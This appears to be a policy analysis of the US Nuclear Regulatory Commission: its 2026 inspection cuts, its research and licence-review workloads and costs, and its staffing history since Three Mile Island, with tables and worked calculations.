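On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved the largest change to the inspection programme since the current system began in 2000. Together with changes made in 2025 and a separate decision on security, it was meant to cut direct baseline inspection by 38 per cent. The staff's estimates for a site with two reactors show where the hours would come from:

| Inspection area | Hours a year in January 2025 | Hours a year proposed | Reduction |
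|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 348 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 81 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 44 |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 138 |
| Problem-solving, events and performance data | 327 | 165 | 162 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 773 |

Direct inspection falls from about 1,010 hours per reactor to about 620. Part of the reduction comes from the 2025 switch to the minimum number of samples, and the rest comes from merging procedures, inspecting some subjects less often and doing some reviews remotely.

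The commissioners changed two parts of the staff's plan, including how often engineering inspections take place. The staff wanted to replace the four-year cycle of these inspections with a smaller inspection of 175 hours every year. According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) memorandum of 25 March, the commissioners kept the 175 hours but required the inspection only every three years. That averages 58 hours a year, 79 per cent less than the old 280 hours a year.

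The other change restored some inspection. Every plant has a corrective action programme, in which the company records problems and tracks whether it has fixed them. A visiting team used to check each programme every two years. The staff proposed sending a team only when something seemed wrong, but the commissioners kept a regular visit, made it every three years, and cut the team by two people. *Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of NRC slides by Obadina and Siwy, gives the result as two inspectors and an average of 35 hours a year.

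The NRC still gives the overall reduction as 38 per cent, but these two changes should make it larger. If the staff's other estimates hold, the new total is:

1,245 − 175 + 58 + 35 = 1,163 hours a year

That is 42 per cent below the old total of 2,018.

Security inspection lost about half its resources, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Two new procedures replaced eight of the previous 11 under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) memorandum of 2 April. By 2028 companies will take over from the NRC in leading the mock attacks that test whether a plant's guards can defend it, and the NRC will observe, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported. The NRC can still see whether the guards fail, but the company will have more influence over how hard the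 test is.

The NRC kept two residents at every plant. Their own baseline work fell by 232 hours a year at a typical site, and NRC staff planned to fill part of that time with tasks specialists used to do. These included 40 to 80 hours on engineering, which will presumably shrink now that engineering inspections are less frequent, and 60 hours on subjects such as security and emergency planning. Residents are also supposed to cover for colleagues and help with inspections after an event, because the staff expected to have fewer specialists available.

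The cuts save less money than their size suggests. If preparation and write-up shrink along with direct inspection, cutting the 2025 baseline hours by about 40 per cent frees roughly 50 people, or one for every two reactors. At the $237,000 per FTE estimated earlier for pay and benefits, that saves about $12 million a year, just over 1 per cent of the NRC's budget. Travel and overhead would add something, but the savings are limited because inspection takes up only a fifteenth of the agency's staff time.

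### The arguments over the cuts

The NRC's main argument is that plants have become safer while the amount of inspection has barely changed. The staff paper compares the early years of the current system with recent ones:

- The number of events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years.
- Unplanned reactor shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half their rate in the first five years, despite a slight recent rise.
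- Findings worse than green have been about 70 per cent less common since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014.

Baseline inspection fell only 7 per cent over the same 25 years, from 2,165 hours per site to 2,012. Closures explain little of the improvement, since the results improved by essentially as much per operating reactor. The staff also argued that some inspections found very little. For example, the team visits to check corrective action programmes had produced no white findings in ten years. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) adds that inspections impose a burden on companies, which the ADVANCE Act and the executive order of May 2025 directed the agency to reduce.

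This evidence supports a reduction, but the staff acknowledged that they couldn't derive the right number of hours from the trends. They attribute much of the fall in serious findings to better equipment, but some of it reflects changes in how the NRC grades security problems.

In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Bradley Crowell called the staff's comparison of hours somewhat misleading. Inspection hours varied between 2000 and 2026, rising to nearly 2,400 per site from 2007 to 2012 and then falling, so some of the improvement in safety followed a period of increased inspection. Crowell still voted for most of the plan, which makes his objections more telling than those of someone who opposed any cut.

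Crowell was mainly concerned that several changes would weaken the same safeguard. With a higher bar for findings, more problems will appear only in the company's own corrective action programme, and the staff wanted to stop the regular team visits to those programmes at the same time. Crowell wrote that pointing to the absence of white findings missed the purpose of the visits, which is to check whether the company can catch its own problems before they become serious. The commissioners evidently agreed in part, since they kept the visits.

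Crowell supported the annual 175-hour engineering inspection but opposed any further reduction until the NRC had reviewed how well it worked. The commissioners reduced it to once every three years without waiting for such a review. They also suspended a planned review of the previous engineering programme, which had begun only in 2023, and ordered a review of the new one after 24 months.

The staff themselves acknowledged that smaller teams might miss long-standing design problems, that inspectors in different regions might become less consistent, and that the NRC might be slower to notice early signs of decline. The official who signed for the Illinois region refused to concur with the paper because of the higher bar for findings.

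The strongest criticism from outside the agency has been about security. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has criticized the NRC's security rules for more than 20 years, argues that the agency has given in to political and industry pressure. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, the group says the cuts undo nearly all the improvements made after the attacks of 11 September. Attacks on nuclear plants are so rare that a good record is little evidence that the guards could stop one. The NRC's argument from past performance is therefore weaker for security than for equipment failures, which happen often enough to be counted.

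The commissioners also told the staff to train regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency's focus "shifts from oversight to licensing". Crowell doubted that the two jobs are interchangeable. The commissioners explicitly allowed for restoring inspection if safety declines, but if Crowell is right, the NRC could find it hard to do so quickly.

### Whether more inspection makes plants safer

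Comparing plants can't easily show whether inspection improves safety, because the NRC sends more inspectors to plants that perform badly, so a simple comparison would make inspection look harmful. Trends over time don't settle the question either. The safety record improved both while inspection was increasing and while it was decreasing, and maintenance, equipment and management improved too. The trends are therefore consistent with inspection having helped a great deal, a little or not at all.

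The number of findings is also a poor measure of safety, since it depends on how hard inspectors look and how they interpret the rules. An inspection that records no violation could mean that the plant followed the rules or that the inspector missed something. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, a 1989 study of NRC inspections by the economist Jonathan Feinstein, therefore jointly estimates how likely a plant is to break a rule and how likely an inspector is to detect the violation.

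Changes in the number of green findings don't necessarily reflect changes in plant safety. In the NRC's records, green findings reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. Regions also used to differ widely in how many they recorded. That gap peaked in 2013 and shrank after the agency gave inspectors guidance and training on what counted as minor.

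The staff knew about this weakness and relied more on shutdowns and dangerous events than on green findings to justify the overall cut. But they also used findings per inspection hour to help decide which procedures to shrink. A procedure with few findings might be unnecessary, or it might be keeping companies careful, and the staff can't tell which from the number of findings. The higher bar for findings will make this harder, because the number of green findings should now fall even if nothing improves at the plants.

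The best-known case of inspectors missing a serious problem is Davis-Besse, a one-reactor plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the high-pressure water. The corrosion had developed over several years, while the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant.

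Later that year, an NRC task force examined the agency's part in the failure. It concluded that the NRC, the company and the wider industry had not followed up properly on earlier experience with leaks and cracked nozzles. The NRC had also failed to connect the information it already had about Davis-Besse. Staffing also contributed because the regional office had vacancies and its managers were concentrating on plants with worse records.

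Davis-Besse therefore partly supports having more inspectors, because a fully staffed region would have had more time for a plant that seemed to be doing well. But people at the NRC had seen some of the warning signs, and a third resident who didn't recognize their importance might have made no difference. The reactor lid is also a passive part, and risk rankings can understate the importance of such parts, so an inspector choosing samples strictly by rank could have had a good reason to look elsewhere.

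The new programme keeps the inspection that covers reactor vessels and cooling pipes, but the staff recommended fewer hours for its review of boric acid corrosion. They cited survey results and the industry's good performance. The reduction may be reasonable, since companies have had more than 20 years to learn from Davis-Besse, but less so if the reviews are part of the reason performance has been good.

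The 2026 cuts could eventually provide better evidence, because they reduced inspection at every plant at about the same time. The NRC plans to finish its overall review in December 2028, two and a half years after the new programme began. Its review of engineering inspections will begin earlier. If the agency spreads the new three-yearly inspections evenly, about a third of plants won't have had one when that review begins.

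## Research and licence reviews

Much of the NRC's technical work takes place away from the plants. Researchers study how reactors could fail, and reviewers decide whether a company may build a reactor, change it or run it for longer. Existing reactors need regular reviews, including reviews of about five licence amendment requests per reactor each year. The effort of reviewing a new plant depends much more on its design and site than on how many reactors it will have. The cost of research does not depend on the number of reactors, since an experiment on melting fuel costs the same however many of them use the result.

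### Why the NRC has its own codes

A company that wants to build or modify a reactor has to show that the reactor would survive certain accidents. Nobody can test this on a working plant, so the company simulates the accidents with programs called computer codes. The NRC has its own codes, so it can simulate the same accidents and compare the results. If it had only the company's results, its reviewers could check the reasoning but might easily miss a flaw in the code.

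When NuScale, which designs small reactors, submitted its accident analyses for approval, the NRC could check them with a code called TRACE. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the commissioners, wrote in its *Biennial Review and Evaluation of NRC Safety Research Program* (2020) that this gave confidence in NuScale's work.

The NRC's TRACE code simulates the flow of water and heat. Other NRC codes cover nuclear physics (SCALE), fuel behaviour (FAST), core melting (MELCOR) and the harm that escaping radioactive material would do (MACCS). New fuels and coolants require new models, so the NRC has to employ people who understand the codes even when it has few applications to review.

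The NRC may not be able to leave research to others, because other funders have mostly studied different things. The National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development* compared the main funders in 1986. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's joint research body, spent about $65 million on nuclear research in 1985, only a third of it on safety. The Department of Energy planned to spend $182 million, at least 70 per cent of it on advanced reactors. The NRC's programme, about $108 million, was all safety research for existing reactors. These figures are old, but an industry still has more reason to study costs and reliability than to look for safety problems that would be expensive to fix.

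In 1986, 83 per cent of the NRC's spending on research contracts went to the national laboratories, most of which belong to the Department of Energy. This made the NRC independent of the companies but less independent of the department, which promotes nuclear power.

It is harder to say how much evidence the NRC should produce for itself. At the NRC's *Briefing on Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research (RES) Programs and Performance* (2001), Dana Powers of the safeguards committee praised the NRC's work on corrosion for striking the right balance. Companies are mainly responsible for understanding corrosion in their plants, but the NRC needs enough expertise to judge what they propose. By 2020 the committee wanted the NRC to produce less data itself and concentrate on identifying the data that companies must provide, while still maintaining its own codes and expertise.

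That division seems sensible because companies have to understand their own materials anyway. But relying on other people's experiments has risks. The Halden test reactor in Norway supplied data on fuel and materials for decades, but its owners announced in June 2018 that it would close, and the NRC was still looking for alternatives in 2020.

The NRC has since gone further in accepting outside data. A rule completed in October 2026 lets companies reuse analyses and test results from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Supporters called the traditional process slow and expensive. Critics worried that some of the data could be classified and that the two departments accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still review each application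 independently and that the safety requirements hadn't changed.

The value of that review will depend on having people who can tell when a military test doesn't apply to a commercial plant. Commissioner Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its most senior and experienced staff.

### How cooling tests led to a new rule

The NRC's research on emergency cooling shows how long it can take to turn a safety question into a rule. If a large pipe breaks, the reactor's cooling water escapes, and pumps have to flood the core before the fuel overheats. In the early 1970s nobody had good evidence of how well the pumps would do this in a full-sized reactor.

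The Atomic Energy Commission responded to the uncertainty with a cautious rule, now section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule limited the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Companies had to use deliberately pessimistic assumptions to show that their reactors would stay below the limit.

The government built the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho to run realistic experiments on emergency cooling. According to the National Academies, LOFT was the most expensive part of the NRC's research programme over the following decade. The Idaho laboratory received about 40 per cent of the research budget in 1975 and 39 per cent, or about $82 million, in 1981, when the budget was four times as large.

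In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a stuck valve and a series of mistakes partly melted the core without any large pipe breaking. In response, the NRC moved research money towards complicated accidents, melting fuel and the strength of containment buildings. It ended LOFT, and by 1986 Idaho's share of the research money was below 18 per cent. Spending on risk assessment research doubled between 1981 and 1986, even though the total budget halved.

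The cooling experiments still led to a new rule. In 1988, about 15 years after the original rule, the NRC began allowing companies to use realistic calculations if they accounted for the uncertainty. By then there were enough test results to estimate how wrong the codes were likely to be. The change also helped the companies, because a less pessimistic calculation can justify running a reactor at higher power.

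New questions about emergency cooling still arise because companies want to keep fuel in their reactors for longer, and heavily used fuel can break into fragments if the cooling water is lost. In April 2026 the NRC finished reviewing EPRI reports on this problem. It also reviewed an EPRI estimate of how often such accidents would happen, based on xLPR, a code the NRC helped to develop. Sharing a code saves effort, but an error in it could mislead both the company and the regulator.

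### What the research costs

The NRC budgeted 177.3 FTEs for its research office in fiscal 2026, or 1.9 per reactor, but projected that the office would use 161.5, or 1.7 per reactor. Even that projection looks high, because the office used 40.2 FTEs in the 14 weeks to 27 June and would have needed to use 49.1 in the final quarter to reach it. At the spring rate, it would have ended the year near 153, or 1.6 per reactor.

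The operating-reactor budget funds one research FTE per reactor, but the office is larger than this suggests because it also studies new reactors and spent fuel. That budget included $42.6 million for research, or $449,000 per reactor. If each researcher costs $237,000 in pay and benefits, as estimated earlier, $19.2 million is left for other expenses, or about $202,000 per reactor. Most of this presumably pays for contractors, since travel has its own budget line.

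NRC research was once a much larger programme:

| Fiscal year | Research budget | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $52 million | Apparently contracts only |
| 1981 (peak) | $209 million | Apparently contracts only |
| 1986 | $108 million | Apparently contracts only |
| 2026 | $62 million | Staff and contracts, operating and new reactors |
| 2027 (request) | $51 million | Staff and contracts, operating and new reactors |

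The older figures seem to exclude salaries, since the 1986 budget is almost the same as the National Academies' total for research contracts that year. On the same pay assumption, only about $25 million of the 2026 figure was for non-staff spending. The contract budget has therefore fallen by nearly 90 per cent since 1981, before inflation.

Research has also become a smaller share of the NRC's budget. The 1986 research budget was equal to about 23 per cent of the $468.2 million total requested in the agency's *FY 1985 Budget Estimates*. Reactor research was 6 per cent of the 2026 budget.

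Some of this decline was reasonable, because LOFT was expensive and much of its work was done. But OMB was already questioning the role of research in nuclear safety when it reviewed the 1982 budget, and the cuts continued long after LOFT closed. At the 2001 briefing, former commissioner Kenneth Rogers reported on a panel of 17 experts that had considered whether the NRC was spending enough. The panel looked at projects the research office wanted but couldn't afford, and the shortfall appeared to be $4 million to $12 million a year.

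Any research office can produce a list of projects it would like to do, so this method tends to find a shortfall. The panel also didn't try to reach a consensus. But it included people from the industry, which would have had to pay for much of the extra research.

The panel was especially worried that the NRC would neglect research on problems that hadn't yet arisen. The agency's other offices request most of the research office's work, usually to help with a decision they already expect to make. This keeps the work useful but can leave gaps when the technology changes. By 2020 the research office had started to set aside a little money for longer-term projects and to rank its work by numerical score. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported both changes, and also wanted the office to get better at ending projects once their questions were answered.

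The NRC's budget request for 2027 would cut operating-reactor research by 16 per cent, from $42.6 million to $36.0 million. Research on new reactors would fall by 23 per cent, from $19.1 million to $14.7 million, and from 57 FTEs to 46. The NRC says it is concentrating on high-priority work at operating reactors and moving resources for new reactors from preparation to licensing. The new-reactor cuts affect computer models, cybersecurity, control systems and very small reactors, among other subjects.

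The NRC could arguably do less preparatory research once the applications arrive. But reviewers will rely on codes and data from earlier research, so a cut now would mostly affect reviews several years later.

### How a licence review works

The NRC's review of the Clinch River project shows the main steps. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, wants to build a small reactor in Tennessee. It applied for a construction permit in two parts, in April and May 2025. NRC staff checked that the application was complete enough to review, accepted it in July, and sent the company a schedule and an estimate of the staff time required.

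Specialists then compare each part of an application with the rules. An engineer might check whether the cooling system has enough backup pumps, while a geologist examines the earthquake risk at the site. They write their conclusions in a safety evaluation, and other staff assess the environmental effects. At Clinch River, the environmental review finished in April 2026 and the safety evaluation on 25 June, less than a year after the NRC accepted the application. The company still needed a hearing and a decision by the commissioners before it could get its permit.

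The safeguards committee also examines new designs. In March 2026 it said it reviews a design's main safety functions and novel features to complement the staff's detailed check against the regulations.

When reviewers can't reach a conclusion from the application, they send the company a formal request for additional information. Some requests are only for confirmation of something the staff have already found. Between April and June 2026 the NRC sent 69 requests about operating reactors, 11 of them for confirmation, and received 63 replies. For operating reactors, a question normally stays open after the reply until the staff finish the evaluation.

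Companies submitted 219 amendment and other licensing requests for operating reactors in the same quarter, so there was about one formal question for every three requests. The NRC sent no formal questions about construction permits for new reactors. Much of the discussion probably happens outside formal questions, because staff and companies also meet and exchange documents, often before the company applies.

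### What a review costs

The NRC estimates the cost of a review by multiplying the expected staff hours by its hourly rate. Its 2027 budget implies charges of about $509,000 per FTE, as calculated earlier. If an FTE yields 1,500 hours of work, a projected cost converts to hours like this:

$509,000 ÷ 1,500 = about $340 an hour

$10.4 million ÷ $340 = about 31,000 hours

The first of these applications is for Long Mott, a plant in Texas with four gas-cooled reactors. Fermi America, also in Texas, wants a combined licence to build and operate four large AP1000 reactors, a design already running in Georgia. The last four would extend existing licences.

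| Application | Reactors | Projected cost | Staff hours | Hours for each reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Mott, construction permit | 4 | $10.4 million | 31,000 | 8,000 |
| Clinch River, construction permit | 1 | $9.35 million | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Fermi America, combined licence | 4 | $21.0 million | 62,000 | 15,000 |
| Clinton, renewal | 1 | $5.4 million | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Robinson, renewal | 1 | $4.0 million | 12,000 | 12,000 |
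| Diablo Canyon, renewal | 2 | $5.2 million | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| Dresden, renewal | 2 | $4.2 million | 12,000 | 6,000 |

(The hours are approximate, and include both safety and environmental reviews.)

Long Mott has four times as many reactors as Clinch River but costs only 11 per cent more to review. The four reactors share a design and a site, so reviewers can apply most of their conclusions to all of them. Similarly, reviewing licence renewals for two reactors at Dresden costs less than reviewing one at Clinton, although differences in the plants' age and condition could explain some of this.

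Reviewing a new plant also takes far more work than overseeing a reactor for a year. The 28,000 hours projected for Clinch River are more than nine times the 2,942 hours per reactor that the NRC spent on inspection and related work in 2025. An agency that has to approve new facilities quickly may need most of its technical staff for reviews, even if it later needs only a few inspectors for each facility.

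The projections could be too high. The NRC had billed only $2.8 million for work at Clinch River through March 2026, and in June it told the company that the review would need less staff time than planned. Bills are an imperfect measure of hours, though, because some applicants with advanced designs pay a reduced rate. Fermi America's projection is even less certain because the company hadn't submitted the last part of its application.

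GAO estimated in 2015 that certifying a new reactor design cost a company $50 million to $75 million in NRC fees, about five to seven times the $10.4 million projected for Long Mott's construction permit. Part of the difference is that the permit is only the first of two licensing stages. The company must also apply for an operating licence, which requires another NRC review.

Certification is expensive, but later applicants can reuse the result. In March 2026 Westinghouse asked the NRC to renew its certification of the AP1000 and update the design to match the reactors it built in Georgia. The NRC planned to finish the review four months after accepting the request. Companies such as Fermi America can then refer to the updated design, which should leave reviewers more time for the site and anything unusual about the plant.

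### The routine load

Most licence reviews are much smaller. An amendment might change the limits on how long a company may run the reactor while a pump is out of service. In the four quarters to June 2026, companies submitted 456 amendment requests for operating reactors:

98 + 100 + 145 + 113 = 456

456 ÷ 95 = 4.8 for each reactor

They also submitted 267 other requests, such as those for rule exemptions, licence transfers and permission to use an alternative to an engineering standard. In total, they submitted 7.6 requests per reactor. There were somewhat fewer separate reviews than requests, since a company can ask for the same thing at several reactors. For example, one review completed in the spring covered nine exemptions.

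An average licence amendment probably takes less than 300 hours of staff time. The NRC assigns 102 FTEs to this kind of licensing in 2027 and forecasts 522 amendments and exemptions, or about 290 hours each. The true average is lower because the same staff also work on restarting closed reactors and increasing the power of others. Even if each amendment took 290 hours, the Long Mott permit would take as much work as about 100 of them.

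The NRC completed 355 amendment reviews in the four quarters, about 100 fewer than companies submitted. The number of open reviews rose from 192 at the end of September 2025 to 310 at the end of June 2026. The government shutdown explains part of the backlog, because reviewers completed only 41 from October to December. But they also completed fewer than they received in each of the next two quarters.

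Nearly all the reviews still met the legal deadlines, but only 60.5 per cent of the amendments completed from January to March met the NRC's own schedules. Most of the others were just a few days late, and the figure recovered to 93.5 per cent the following quarter.

The NRC's forecast of a smaller workload in 2027 looks optimistic. It forecasts 522 amendments and exemptions combined, but in the first half of 2026 companies submitted amendments alone at a rate of 516 a year. The NRC also expects 16 applications in 2027 to increase reactors' power.

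### What grows with the number of reactors

The 2027 request gives a rough idea of how much of this work depends on the number of reactors:

| Work | FTEs, 2027 request | What it mostly follows |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments, exemptions, power increases and restarts | 102 | Changes at existing reactors |
| Licence renewals | 43 | Age and number of plants |
| Examining reactor operators | 40 | Number of operators |
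| Reviewing general methods and designs for existing reactors | 13 | Number of methods and designs |
| Licensing new reactors | 161 | Number of applications and new designs |
| Research on operating and new reactors | 134 | Unanswered safety questions |
| Rulemaking for operating and new reactors | 47 | Changes in law, policy and technology |

The first three rows come to 185 FTEs, or 1.9 for each existing reactor. This part of the work would grow most directly if more reactors were running, but not in exact proportion. Amendments depend on how often companies change their plants, so a few reactors with frequent upgrades could create more work than many that stay the same. Renewals come in waves. Each renewal lasts 20 years, so 95 reactors would average about five renewals a year if these were evenly spread, but the NRC is budgeting for 11 applications in 2027.

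The NRC can save work by reviewing a method once for use at many plants. A manufacturer describes the method, such as a way of calculating how fuel behaves, in what the NRC calls a topical report. Once the NRC approves the method, companies can cite it in their own applications. The NRC expects to receive 22 of these reports for operating reactors in 2027. If every plant had a different design, reviewers would have to repeat much more of the work.

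The amount of licensing work for new reactors is also hard to forecast. Robertson (2025) notes in *Launch the Next Nuclear Corps for a More Flexible Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the industry expected to expand after Congress introduced tax incentives in 2005, but cheap natural gas made new plants unattractive. The NRC had to adjust when the expected growth didn't happen. The 2027 request is based on seven reviews of construction permits for advanced reactors. If a few of those projects were delayed, the agency would have more reviewers than it needed that year.

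Research and rulemaking are least connected to the number of reactors. The United States has more power reactors now than in 1981, yet the NRC spends far less on research. The safeguards committee and the boards that hold licensing hearings had about 48 FTEs in the 2026 budget, and the NRC would still need many of those people if it oversaw only a few plants.

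## How the NRC's size changed after Three Mile Island

In 1982, three years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC had about 44 staff for each operating reactor. By mid-2026 it had about 26. The largest changes in this ratio came from reactors that companies were building or said they would build, and from the departure of hundreds of staff since 2024. The accident explains little of the variation.

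| Date | Headcount | FTEs | Operating reactors | Staff for each reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1982 | | 3,468 | 78 | 44 |
| Fiscal 1985 (forecast) | | 3,325 | 96 | 35 |
| Early fiscal 2006 | 3,100 | | 103 | 30 |
| Fiscal 2010 | | 4,000 | 104 | 38 |
| January 2016 | 3,625 | | 99 | 37 |
| Fiscal 2018 | | 3,190 | 99 | 32 |
| July 2024 | 2,957 | | 94 | 31 |
| Fiscal 2025 | | 2,809 | 95 | 30 |
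| June 2026 | 2,477 | | 95 | 26 |
| Fiscal 2026 (projection) | | 2,453 | 95 | 26 |

The figures for the 1980s come from the NRC's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1984/85* (1983). The 2006 headcount is from GAO's *Human Capital* (2007), and the 2010 figure, a minimum, is from ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Update Senate Panel Cites Declining Staff Levels*. Reactor counts before 2024 are approximate because plants opened and closed during the year.

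Mixing headcount and FTEs makes only a small difference here. The NRC's *Strategic Workforce Plan* (2016) gives a headcount of 3,625, excluding the inspector general's office, against a target of 3,600 FTEs for the same year. A difference of one or two staff per reactor between neighbouring ratios could still come from the change of unit.

The NRC had its largest staff in about 2010 but its highest ratio in 1982, when far fewer reactors were running.

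### Growth before the accident

The NRC was already expanding quickly when the accident happened. Its yearly spending, as listed by OpenTheBooks, more than tripled between 1975 and 1979. Inflation was high in those years, so the table also converts the amounts to 1982 prices:

| Fiscal year | Spending | In 1982 prices | For each operating reactor, in 1982 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $180 million | $305 million | $4.8 million |
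| 1978 | $271 million | $401 million | $5.7 million |
| 1980 | $378 million | $443 million | $6.2 million |
| 1982 | $442 million | $442 million | $5.7 million |

The NRC's real spending rose by about 30 per cent in the two years before the accident and by only about 10 per cent in the four years after. Its spending per reactor was the same in 1982 as in 1978. Spending is a rough guide to staff numbers, because nearly half of the 1982 budget went to research, mostly by outside contractors. But these figures are still evidence against the idea that Three Mile Island turned a small regulator into a large one.

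### The accident and the inspectors

The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. Pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then failed to close, so cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators had no clear signal that the valve was open. They thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

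Nilsen (2026) writes in *Trump has undermined the agency* that the Three Mile Island accident had very minor effects on people's health. In the preface to *Three Mile Island*, a historian of the NRC still calls it the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

The NRC had begun stationing resident inspectors at 20 sites in 1978, but Three Mile Island was apparently not one of them. The first NRC staff reached the plant about six hours after the accident began, coming from the regional office near Philadelphia. A plant without a resident inspector typically received two inspections a month, each lasting two to five days (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980, *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program*).

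A resident inspector could have told the NRC sooner what was happening, but would have been less likely to prevent the damage. The operators made their worst mistake within minutes, before dawn, and an inspector coming in from home would have faced the same misleading instruments.

### What the inquiries blamed

Two inquiries examined the NRC's part in the accident, and neither treated the number of staff as the main problem.

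President Carter appointed the first inquiry into the accident, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 the Kemeny Commission concluded that people and organisations were more at fault than equipment. It found that the NRC was so occupied with licensing new plants that it gave too little attention to the safety of those already running. NRC staff had also concentrated on large pipe breaks and neglected small failures, operator training and control room design. The commission recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator, because nobody was clearly in charge.

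The NRC set up the other inquiry itself, under the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. Its January 1980 report criticized the agency's management at least as harshly and also recommended a single head. It focused particularly on a warning the NRC had missed. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as the operators at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. The Davis-Besse reactor survived because it was running at low power. People at the NRC and the reactor's manufacturer knew about the event, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

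After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC created an office to compare events at different plants. Twice as many inspectors would not necessarily have helped if none of them had this job. According to the NRC's *Transition Briefing Book* (1980), by November 1980 the agency also had a division for human factors, a group for emergency preparedness and an office for the damaged reactor. A reorganisation that year kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more authority.

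The inquiries therefore changed what NRC staff paid attention to. Staff per reactor can't measure such a change, and the 1978 ratio would have been the same whether or not someone was reading the reports from Davis-Besse.

### From travelling inspectors to residents

The NRC's predecessor began testing the use of resident inspectors in June 1974, before the Three Mile Island accident, although the resident programme is often described as a response to it. At the time, inspectors travelled from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). They spent the rest preparing and evaluating inspections. NRC staff told the commissioners that, with so little time on site, inspectors had to rely heavily on the companies' own records.

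For the trial, two inspectors moved closer to the plants, and each covered two sites. Over two years they spent more time on site and learned more about the plants. The NRC found no clear evidence that they had become less objective. It then compared four ways of expanding the idea:

- Station an inspector near each cluster of sites, as in the trial.
- Station at least one inspector full time at each site.
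- Inspect operating plants around the clock.
- Inspect around the clock and also monitor the control room continuously.

The NRC chose the second option. It expected this to more than double inspectors' time on site while costing only 30 per cent more than the existing programme. Round-the-clock inspection would have cost much more, and the agency didn't think it would make inspectors correspondingly more useful. President Carter asked the NRC for a resident programme in April 1977, and the commissioners approved one that June.

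Early results supported the choice. Greher and colleagues reported that residents spent more than half their time on inspection, compared with about a quarter for inspectors based in the regions. The NRC therefore got about twice as much inspection from each inspector by changing where inspectors worked. A ratio of staff to reactors would not have shown this improvement either.

After the accident, the NRC expanded its resident inspector programme and carried it out much faster. In July 1979 the inspection office proposed an inspector for every reactor, in addition to one for the site as a whole. The commissioners approved a smaller expansion, with two resident inspectors at sites with one or two reactors and three at sites with three. The fiscal 1980 budget provided 146 more posts for the expansion.

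The NRC struggled to fill its resident inspector posts. It had planned to have 49 inspectors at resident sites by the end of September 1979 but had only 40, partly because the response to the accident took people away. The new target for September 1980 was 157. Many of the recruits were experienced regional inspectors, and officials worried that the regions would temporarily be less able to inspect plants and respond to problems. At the end of November 1979, eight months after the accident, 33 of the 64 sites with reactors running or in final testing still had no resident inspector.

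By 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Placing two at every site took longer. An NRC roster from 1980 shows plans for one resident inspector each at Vermont Yankee and Yankee Rowe, both single-reactor sites. The January 1983 budget called for only "at least one" at each operating site.

Congress had worried from the start that resident inspectors would grow too close to the companies and that no one person could understand a whole plant. The second resident was meant to help with both. The companies liked the programme, mainly because they could discuss technical problems with someone who knew the plant, but they would not say that residents made plants safer.

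The 146 posts are the clearest measure of growth that the accident caused. They were about two for each reactor then running, or 4 per cent of the NRC's staff in 1982. The accident's full effect was larger, because the agency also needed people to write new requirements and check that every plant had met them. Some of those requirements applied to plants still under construction, so nobody can fully separate the work created by the accident from that created by the building boom.

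### Why the ratio was so high in 1982

Many of the NRC's staff in 1982 were working on reactors that hadn't yet started operating. They reviewed applications for operating licences and inspected construction sites, several of which had serious quality problems. This work raised the number of staff per operating reactor.

By the 1990s, 110 reactors were operating, as POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* notes. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) is a group that investigates federal agencies. Dividing the 1982 staff by the later number of reactors gives a very different ratio:

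3,468 ÷ 110 = 31.5 staff for each reactor

This correction is rough because companies cancelled some of the plants they were building. Still, it suggests that the NRC in 1982 was about the right size, by its later standards, for the industry it expected to oversee.

The NRC also appears to need few additional staff for a new reactor after reviewing it. Between 1982 and 1985, about 18 more reactors started operating, while the NRC planned to use 143 fewer FTEs. If staffing had stayed level, the number of FTEs per reactor would still have fallen from 44 to 36, so the new reactors account for most of the drop to 35.

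The NRC also planned to cut its headquarters by 378 FTEs, or 14 per cent, and to add 235 in the regions, or 30 per cent, partly because it was transferring licensing and enforcement work to the regional offices. NRC officials at a budget meeting in the early 1980s also expected to need fewer licensing staff as applications fell. Inspection and enforcement grew slightly, from 959 FTEs to 990, because the completed plants still needed inspectors.

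### Hiring for reactors that never came

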